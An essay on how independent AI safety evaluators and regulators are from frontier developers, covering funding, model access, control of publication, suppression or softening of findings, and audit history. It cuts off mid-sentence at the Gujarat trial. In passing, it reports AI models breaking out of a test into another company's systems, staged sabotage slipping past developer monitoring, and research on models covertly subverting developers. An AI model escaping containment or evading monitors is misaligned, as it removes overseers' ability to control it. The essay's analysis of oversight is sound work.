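# Independence of AI safety evaluators and regulators from the companies they assess

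## Who assesses AI companies, and how the companies can influence them

An AI safety assessment examines an AI model, or the company behind it, to find out how dangerous the model could be and whether the company's precautions work. Most concern frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as in cyberattacks; behavior the developer did not intend; theft of models and data, or tampering with them; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

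Frontier developers hold most of what an assessor needs, including unreleased models, internal logs and the staff who know how things work in practice. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. An assessor is independent to the extent that developers don't control these things.

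### What an evaluation produces

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or describes a property of a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An assessment can include either or both. An audit is a more systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

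*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several types of test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. In red-teaming, testers attack the model's safeguards. Agentic evaluations measure how well a model carries out long tasks with tools, and propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have, for example, only internet search.

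A test score reveals little about safety until somebody interprets it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. It warns that "capture the flag" hacking exercises may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack real systems, and that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology. Testers also have to vary the prompts and tools to bring out a model's full abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. When they do it badly, a capable model looks harmless.

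An assessment therefore produces a qualified conclusion. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who, in three weeks of testing through an API (the connection by which outside software sends requests to a model), found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding could be true even of a dangerous model, because three weeks may have been too short, the developer may have supplied a weaker version, or the testers may have given up early on elicitation. What counts as "reliably" is also a matter of judgment. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what frontier assessments need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details help a reader weigh the conclusion, but the list does not cover who paid the assessor or who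 could change the text.

### Four kinds of assessor

A developer's own team is the first to assess a new model and knows the company's systems better than anyone outside. Under the safety frameworks that frontier developers follow, internal teams test whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. But the team works for the company that wants to release the model, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the key difficulties of AI evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early as a launch date approaches. Some companies have an internal audit department that is partly separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count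 that as independent either.

AI companies can pay outside firms to assess them. These firms may be specialists in AI testing, law or accounting firms, or security companies that break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues report that in autumn 2026 Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture on a full-service evaluation practice. Manufacturers likewise pay testing organizations such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products, an arrangement that can work where buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. But developers can also pay outsiders to contribute expertise or extra staff to their own testing, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "supplementation" and lists among the uses of third parties. When a developer's safety report names an outside firm, readers therefore need to know whether the firm checked the developer's work or did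 part of it.

Nonprofit evaluators funded by donations take no fee from the developer. The best-known example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US organization funded mostly by foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the units in which developers meter the use of their models, so free tokens are worth money, and a developer can stop supplying them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) scores who controls the resources behind an evaluation, and counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own but a provider's credits as only partly so.

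The remaining assessors are government bodies. UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center in the Commerce Department, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. Public bodies do not have to sell their services to the companies they test, but they compete with those companies for specialists, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough of them. They also answer to politicians, who may or may not benefit from a critical report.

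### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which publishes the standards for audits of American public bodies, defines independence of mind, also called independence in fact, as a state in which no influence compromises the auditor's professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that something had compromised that judgment.

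The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires auditors of listed companies to appear impartial as well as be impartial, because people can generally judge a state of mind only from external facts. Under its rule, an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal small-business loan program, who should not audit that program. The auditor may be fair-minded, but has a personal interest in the result of the audit.

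An assessor can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or in appearance but not in fact. A tester married to a developer's head of research may still write an accurate and scathing report. Her colleague, who has no ties to the company, may tone down a finding because he fears that the developer will not invite him back, and no register of interests will show it. Checking for ties can therefore identify assessors whose judgment is likely to be compromised, but it cannot prove that an assessor's judgment was independent.

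The appearance test is also harder to apply to frontier AI, because it assumes an outsider who knows the facts, and readers of AI assessments often do not. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, evaluators typically worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers sometimes used evaluators without naming them. An assessment made on those terms may be honest, but a reasonable outsider has no grounds for concluding that it is.

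### Expertise, neutrality and legal authority

Assessors need technical skill as well as independence. An assessor with no ties to any AI company will still publish a wrong conclusion if they mistake a puzzle-solving test for a hacking test. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of those who do learned them at frontier developers or hold shares in one, so a strict rule against ties reduces the number of qualified assessors.

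Neutrality is close to independence, and auditors partly merge the two. GAO treats strong political or ideological convictions as a "bias threat" to independence. For AI assessments it helps to keep them apart, because an assessor's own convictions are a different source of bias from a company's influence. METR states that it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and that such a loss could do enormous harm. A sceptic may suspect that people with this concern will interpret ambiguous evidence pessimistically. That is a fair worry about METR's neutrality, but it gives no reason to think that a developer can sway METR's findings. The remedy is to publish methods and data so that others can rerun the analysis.

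Legal authority, meaning the power to demand documents, impose fines or stop a release, is separate from independence. A regulator with all of these powers may still have come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as capture, while a nonprofit with none of them may say exactly what it thinks. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the role of lawmakers, who decide which risks call for regulation, from that of verifiers, who report whether a given system meets the requirements. Otherwise, they argue, verifiers could be accused of pressing their own priorities.

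### Five channels of influence

GAO sorts threats to an auditor's independence into seven categories, ranging from financial self-interest to the auditor's place in a government hierarchy. For someone checking an AI assessment, it is more practical to sort them by the means a company or government can use to influence an assessor, which are money, staff, access, control of publication, and political or legal pressure. The examples below are invented and involve a frontier developer called Corvane and a testing firm called Larch.

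AI companies' money influences evaluators mostly through the expectation of future work. Reputable companies don't pay an evaluator more for a favorable result, and Brundage and colleagues note that banning such payments is insufficient, since the evaluator may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. Suppose an AI company, Corvane, provides 60 percent of the income of an evaluator, Larch. Larch's report is due in February, and its contract comes up for renewal in March. No one at Corvane mentions the renewal, but a manager at Larch who is worried about losing the contract changes "inadequate" to "needs improvement" in the report.

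A company can influence individual testers even when their organization has no financial conflict of interest. GAO's examples include negotiating for a job with the audited organization, having a direct financial interest in it, having a close relative in its management, and having recently worked there in a position to influence what the auditor now examines. At Larch, the lead tester has applied for a job on Corvane's safety team, and her interview is a week after she submits her findings.

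A developer can use access to influence an evaluator in two ways. It controls which version of the model and which records the evaluator can see, and for how many days. The evaluator also risks losing access next time. Corvane lets Larch test its new model for four days with all the safety filters switched on, and declines to supply a version without them. Larch truthfully reports that it found no dangerous behavior, but readers learn very little from this about what the model could do if someone got past the filters.

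A developer can control what is published after an evaluator finishes its work. The contract may give the developer an approval right, so that no report can appear without its consent, or a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information. Suppose the evaluator Larch plants thirty acts of sabotage in the systems of Corvane, a developer, and Corvane's monitoring misses eleven. If Corvane removes both numbers as confidential, readers of the published report learn only that the monitoring has "room for improvement".

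Political and legal pressure can come from a government as well as from a company. The threats to independence that GAO lists include an outsider's power to overrule auditors on a report's content and an audit office's position inside the chain of command it audits. Adan and colleagues point out that private researchers who probe AI models risk legal threats and loss of access. In the invented case, Corvane is about to announce a large data center in a marginal district. A minister calls the head of the national testing body and asks whether its critical report could wait until after the ceremony.

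GAO requires auditors to consider threats to their independence together as well as individually, because several threats that are acceptable alone may be unacceptable in combination. For example, a tester who has applied for a job at the company, has four days to do the testing, and works under a contract that lets the company redact the findings is in a worse position than a tester who faces only one of these pressures.

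### Why independence comes in degrees

GAO lets auditors either eliminate a threat to their independence or reduce it to an "acceptable level", at which a reasonable and informed outsider would probably still call them independent. Independence has more degrees in AI evaluation, because the work depends on so many resources that others own. Adan and colleagues say an independent evaluator must have the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence; the practical ability to run and repeat the tests; and the means to continue over time. An evaluator may have one of these without the others. In a 2025 joint testing exercise by government institutes, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but nothing in the published record indicates that it ran any of the models. Across twelve African evaluation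 projects, Adan and colleagues found that teams which designed the evaluation but did not control the computing power, funding and model access it required were at most partially independent.

Outside evaluators depend even more on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but see too little to judge the risk. Someone who tests only the public product does not need permission to publish, but cannot see the models a company uses internally or whether staff follow the written safety policy.

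Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, in which deeper access lets auditors detect more. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with API access and some company documents, and takes most of what the company says on trust. Such an audit can reveal obvious dangerous capabilities, but not deliberate concealment or differences between documented and actual practice. At the second level, the auditor spends months with samples of internal logs, records of decisions and staff from several departments, and can find sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results. Auditors would catch most concealment only at the third level, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring over years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible.

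Each step up in access requires more cooperation from the company, and gives the auditor more to lose if the company withdraws it. This is especially true of embedded assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes these as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Brundage and colleagues address the problem with independence rules that get stricter as access deepens. At the lowest level, they accept ordinary disclosure of conflicts. At the second, they want cooling-off periods (a set time during which people may not move between auditor and company), income from a wider range of clients and public terms of engagement. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

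## Why evaluators must be free to publish critical findings

An assessment can do some good even if nobody outside the company reads it, because a developer that learns of a flaw in time can fix it before release. Everyone else needs the findings themselves. Customers choosing a model, insurers pricing a policy and legislators drafting a law have to act on what evaluators publish. The argument for free publication is about what these readers can believe:

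1. Developers gain from favorable reports and lose from critical ones.
2. Outsiders cannot see the evidence on which a report rests.
3. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds.
4. Readers can therefore rely on a favorable report only if a critical one would also have appeared.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion is too simple. A critical finding can be dropped or softened, and each misleads readers in a different way.

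### Do the premises hold?

Developers gain from good reviews. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company which passes a rigorous audit has an advantage in bidding for government contracts, and may be able to use the audit as evidence in court. But developers also suffer from flaws that nobody finds. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", in a statement quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A sensible developer therefore wants evaluators to find its flaws, but may not want them to tell its customers and competitors. So generous access during testing doesn't guarantee that the results will be published.

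Outsiders also mostly cannot see the evidence. Anyone can test a released model and may catch a developer in a false claim about it, but Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version described a large speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI, but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but nobody who read only that version could tell how close the estimate was to double.

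The premise about goodwill is the hardest to test. METR has published critical findings and kept its access. In March 2026 it described new vulnerabilities in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In May it concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's list of publications, it later evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

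A list of published reports omits any that a developer blocked or an evaluator decided not to write. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence about that review, but weak evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a more damaging one, or how another developer would have behaved. METR, which conducted the review, can also risk offending a developer more easily than most evaluators can. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, none of it from AI companies. A firm like the fictional Larch, which gets 60 percent of its income from the developer Corvane, has much more to lose, as do financial auditors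 whose clients pay them.

Even if most evaluators resist this pressure, readers who cannot tell which ones did have to discount every evaluator's reports.

### What a clean report is worth

To see how large the discount should be, suppose there are 1,000 models, and 200 of them have a serious flaw. For innocent reasons, such as a shortage of testers, nobody assesses 300 of the models. The flaw is as common among these as among the rest, so 60 of them have it. Evaluators test the other 700, of which 140 have the flaw. Their tests catch 112 of the 140, or 80 percent, and miss 28. The tests raise no false alarms, so the 560 tested models without the flaw all pass.

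If evaluators publish everything, 588 models receive a clean report: the 560 sound ones and the 28 whose flaw the tests missed. A model with a clean report therefore has a 28 in 588 chance of having the flaw, or about 5 percent. Of the 300 models without a report, 60 have the flaw. This is the same 20 percent that a reader would have assumed without any testing, so the lack of a report is uninformative.

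Now suppose that developers block publication of every adverse finding. A model with one of the 588 clean reports still has a 5 percent chance of having the flaw. But the 112 models that failed now have no public report, like the 300 that nobody tested. Of these 412 models, 172 have the flaw, or about 42 percent. A buyer who assumes that a model without a report has not been tested underestimates the risk by about half.

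When evaluators soften an adverse finding, they still publish a report, but it is milder or clean. If they turn half of the 112 adverse findings into clean reports, they add 56 flawed models to the 588 that already have clean reports. Of those 644 models, 84 have the flaw, or about 13 percent. A model with no published report still has a 20 percent chance of having the flaw.

| Treatment of adverse findings | Clean reports (flawed models) | Chance of a flaw given a clean report | Models without a report (flawed models) | Chance of a flaw given silence |
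|---|---|---|---|---|
| All published | 588 (28) | 4.8% | 300 (60) | 20% |
| All suppressed | 588 (28) | 4.8% | 412 (172) | 41.7% |
| Half softened into clean reports | 644 (84) | 13.0% | 300 (60) | 20% |

Readers can use the formulas below to try other assumptions. Let p be the share of models with the flaw, d the share of flaws that tests catch, and s the share of adverse findings that evaluators soften. The chance of a flaw given a clean report is then p(1 − d + ds) / [p(1 − d + ds) + 1 − p]. With p = 0.2, d = 0.8 and s = 0.5, this is 0.12 / 0.92, or 13 percent. If evaluators soften every adverse finding, s is 1 and the chance is p, so a clean report carries no information. Now let u be the share of models that nobody tests and q the share of adverse findings that developers suppress. The chance of a flaw when no report appears is p[u + (1 − u)dq] / [u + (1 − u)pdq]. With the same p and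 d, u = 0.3, and developers suppressing every adverse finding, this is 0.172 / 0.412, or 42 percent.

Suppression therefore makes the absence of a report misleading, while softening makes the reports themselves misleading, so the two need different remedies. A public list of every assessed model would expose suppression, because in this example all 112 listed models without a report would be flawed. The list would not expose softening, since models with softened findings still have reports. To prevent softening, evaluators need control over the wording of their conclusions, and readers need enough of the evidence to notice when the wording doesn't fit it.

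The example also shows that a clean report can be worth reading even when a critical one would never have been published, provided that evaluators write clean reports only for models that passed. In practice this condition is easily broken, because a developer that can block a report can also bargain over its wording. If Corvane tells Larch that it can publish the report once "inadequate" becomes "needs improvement", Corvane is using its power to block the report to get a softer one.

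A developer that can withhold unfavorable results can repeat a test until it gets a favorable one. Suppose it commissions two independent tests of each model and publishes a clean result if it gets one. A flawed model fails only if both tests catch the flaw, which happens 64 percent of the time, and the chance of a flaw given a clean report rises from 5 to about 8 percent. With five tests, that chance is about 14 percent, which is worse than softening half of the findings. Real tests tend to miss the same flaws, so repeated attempts would help the developer less than in this example. Still, the risk is a good reason to adopt the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues recommend to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

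Few evaluation reports are entirely favorable or entirely critical, which makes it easier to soften their criticism. In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the company's report, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A press officer could truthfully write that METR "agreed with our conclusion" while leaving out this main criticism.

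### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a flaw, but people disagree when the risk is losing control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this disagreement makes much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies premature. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity.

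To verify something, an evaluator needs a precise claim and an accepted way of checking it. Cotra thinks both are missing. Companies describe their safety in terms too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), but training may just have taught the model to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently say how high the risk could get even a few months ahead, because AI may start to improve itself much faster.

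Cotra proposes that outside investigators work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie about what they saw, but they could use the published evidence to reach their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgment.

She expects publication to have several benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it. Social and legal obstacles make this very hard to arrange privately, so they learn about each other's methods mainly through publication. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently, since an AI catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from rapid progress. Publication would also show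 which evaluators are good, because nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, is more optimistic than Cotra about verification. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo also wants public reports, so the two disagree mainly about whether there is anything definite to verify. That depends on the claim. If Corvane says that its monitoring catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts, Larch can stage some attempts and count how many are caught. But no accepted test exists for a claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low, so readers need to see the evidence. Asking companies for testable claims might let evaluators answer some questions that they can't test now.

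Cotra argues for more than the freedom to publish conclusions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic did not suppress the unwelcome conclusion, but readers cannot judge for themselves whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, which is what Cotra wants them to be able to do.

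Cotra accepts that her own standard will never be fully met, because staff time is limited and companies' intellectual property needs protection. The report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but METR didn't release its prompts or code.

### Danger, secrecy and cooperation

Some information would be dangerous to publish, which justifies withholding that information but not the critical finding itself. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, makes openness the default but lists material that evaluators should hold back, including questions and answers about building weapons, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set, since a test becomes useless if developers train future models on its questions. The institute also distinguishes between audiences. If Larch finds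 a phrase that gets Corvane's model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it should give the phrase to Corvane and perhaps to a government institute. It can tell the public that the safeguards failed, how often they failed, and in general terms how it tested them.

Commercial secrets are more difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training methods among the information that the company cannot publish, and proposes that evaluators see it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. This works well when the finding can be stated without revealing the secret. For example, Larch can report that Corvane's monitoring missed eleven of thirty acts of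 sabotage without describing how the monitoring works.

Redaction works badly when the confidential information is itself the evidence. Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". People who worry about a race between AI companies have reason to take that concern seriously, but it conflicts directly with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from each other's disclosures. Rivals can use details of a good monitoring system to become safer, but evaluators may have to accept redactions of details that rivals could use to speed up their research. Evaluators should then state how far their conclusions depend on the missing material, as METR did.

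Developers may also stop cooperating if they expect bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues point out that while assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on reputational and legal risks that other companies avoid. Their main reply is that an assessment cannot reassure anyone unless it might turn up something embarrassing. They suggest letting developers check the facts, publish a response and report later on what they fixed. They also mention exit clauses, under which a developer could withdraw before the findings appear, but these would again let developers suppress critical findings.

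Suppose that in the example the right to publish led half of the developers to refuse assessment. Evaluators would then find 56 flaws instead of 112, but would publish all 56 instead of none. If publicity got all 56 fixed, secrecy would remove more flaws only if developers fixed more than half of the 112 reported to them privately. They might, but under secrecy only the developers would know. The developers who refuse are also unlikely to be a random half, because those who expect bad results have the most reason to refuse. If readers know that an evaluator offered an assessment on open terms, a refusal is therefore some evidence that the developer expected bad results.

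So far, publication does not seem to have ended cooperation at the leading companies. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026. In October, according to METR, one employee from each organization reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. But this evidence comes from a few developers that chose to take part, in a year when their chief executives were promising more outside scrutiny. Smaller or less willing companies may behave differently.

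### Immature tests

Evaluators who are free to publish can still be wrong. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, warns that the science is too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testers can underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full abilities, or overestimate it by practicing on the same tasks they later use for the test. They also often have little time before a model's release. UK AISI would not make strong claims based on automated tests alone. Methods have since improved, but according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), government institutes are still working on open questions such as how to evaluate AI agents.

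Weak tests are a reason to distrust clean reports at least as much as critical ones. If the tests in the example caught only half of all flaws, a clean report would leave an 11 percent chance of a flaw even if every evaluator were honest. That is nearly as high as the chance when evaluators soften half their findings. Readers can allow for weak tests only if evaluators publish their methods and uncertainty. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, is 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 percent may be no better.

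Developers have a fair complaint about false alarms. If the tests wrongly failed 5 percent of the 560 sound models, they would produce 28 false accusations alongside the 112 correct ones, and one critical report in five would be mistaken. A developer should be able to see a draft, correct errors and publish its disagreement, but it doesn't need the power to stop the report to do any of these.

### Do evaluations mainly serve the companies?

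Some campaigners who want a ban on superintelligent AI think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that finding a dangerous capability helps only if somebody then has to act on it, which the law has seldom required. They also think evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. They say charities and taxpayers pay for testing that helps the companies, which also get to mention their respected outside partners, while talented people who might have campaigned for regulation write test questions instead.

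Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges concludes that comparing METR to a bank supervisor gives the public a false idea of how much oversight exists.

Gyges is right about authority, since METR can publish a criticism but cannot make Anthropic delay a model. The broader claim that evaluations crowd out regulation is less convincing, because a legislature that wants to require outside testing needs people who know how to do it. Some requirements now exist. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must use independent external evaluators, and an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

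The complaint about the burden of proof is stronger. Even in the example's best case, where evaluators are honest and their tests are fairly good, one in twenty models with a clean report has a serious flaw. That rate may be tolerable if the flaw is a tendency to give bad tax advice, but it would be absurd to accept it for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe. A company that presents a clean report as proof of safety in such a case is misusing the report.

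How much the companies benefit also depends on who controls publication. Under a confidential contract, Corvane can announce that Larch tested its model without saying that the model failed. Corvane then benefits from Larch's reputation, and Larch cannot correct the impression. If Larch is free to publish, Corvane can still announce the test, but customers can look up the result.

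## Deciding who pays and who appoints the evaluator

A contract that lets an evaluator publish whatever it finds does little to protect its independence if it cannot afford to lose the client. Whoever pays the evaluator can stop paying, and whoever appoints it can choose a more lenient one next time. Frontier developers usually appoint their own evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", so each developer also decides whether to use an outside evaluator at all.

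The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual warning about such arrangements. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron did not need to bribe Andersen, which already risked losing the consulting work. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

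Credit ratings offer broader evidence of the problem than a single scandal can. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

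After Enron, the US Congress put auditors of public companies under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of this. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

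### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research charges for its evaluations because it believes a lasting evaluation industry must be financially self-sustaining. Under its rules, set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

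These rules stop a developer from buying a good result directly or adding a gift to the fee. They do less to protect the evaluator's next contract, which may still depend on how much the developer liked the last report. The published norms set no limit on how much of Apollo Research's income may come from one developer. In November 2026, Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI that involved six evaluators over four months, or two person-years of work. At market rates, losing a contract of that size would be a serious loss for a small firm.

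Apollo also has investors now. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. According to Apollo Research (2026), a separate product arm will sell safety tools, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents, and will give priority to companies at the frontier of building or using them. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo evaluates its models, which would give Apollo a conflict of interest uncomfortably like Andersen's.

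Apollo's main protection against this is two board seats reserved for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. A special mandate lets these directors put the mission ahead of other considerations. The second seat will exist only once the board has six members. In January the board had three, so the other two directors could outvote the one mission director unless the mandate includes a veto.

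A large consultancy such as Accenture, Anthropic's partner in the new evaluation practice, could lose an evaluation contract without going out of business. But size alone does not protect a firm's independence, since Andersen was also very large. Consultancies sell many services, and the evaluation fee may be a small part of what a firm earns through its relationship with a developer. If the firm also helps other clients install the developer's models, a critical report could reduce its own sales.

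Developers can also influence evaluations by paying for the tests. Soon after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic offered to fund outsiders to build benchmarks for its future models, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. The field needs more tests, but if developers pay for most of the new ones, they decide which dangers evaluators can measure well, even if they never interfere with the scores.

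### Donations and free access

METR avoids the renewal problem by taking no money from AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened this rule and now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction.

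Free model access is harder to give up. Barnes listed it among METR's conflicting incentives and added that several labs provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year in cash, all from donors, and also uses free tokens with a list price of $4 million. It can truthfully state that it takes no money from AI companies, although they supply 29 percent of its resources. Publishing the value of the tokens, and keeping enough cash to buy them if a developer withdrew the offer, would make it more independent. Free tokens for general research are more of a concern than tokens for testing the developer's own model, which any evaluator needs to do its job.

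Donors can also have a stake in the companies being evaluated. METR does not accept donations from current employees of frontier companies, but a donor may have made a fortune at such a company or own shares in one. One of METR's named donors, Schmidt Sciences, was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and METR has worked with Google DeepMind on pilot risk assessments. The link is remote, and nothing suggests it has affected METR's work. Readers can judge for themselves because METR names the donor.

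Donors' shared views about AI risk are a more realistic worry than any shares they hold in AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo as part of its focus on potential risks from advanced AI, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. Donors who give for this reason already think the risks are serious. They may never comment on a result, but they influence which risks evaluators study, and an evaluator that repeatedly found nothing to worry about might struggle to raise its next grant. METR's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has a strong interest in extreme risks, but also general foundations such as Packard and Pew, so METR depends less on any one school of thought.

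Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* raises a similar objection to the UN panel's funding. The panel warns that a few rich countries and companies hold too much power over AI, but three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for its work.

Developers that pay for evaluations tend to pull evaluators toward reassurance, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe tend to pull them toward criticism. An evaluator's finding is especially credible when it goes against the pressure from its funder. METR's agreement in May 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low is more credible because of METR's own concerns and its funders.

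### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI: the regulator certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

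The safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. A random 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The system changed for the other 233:

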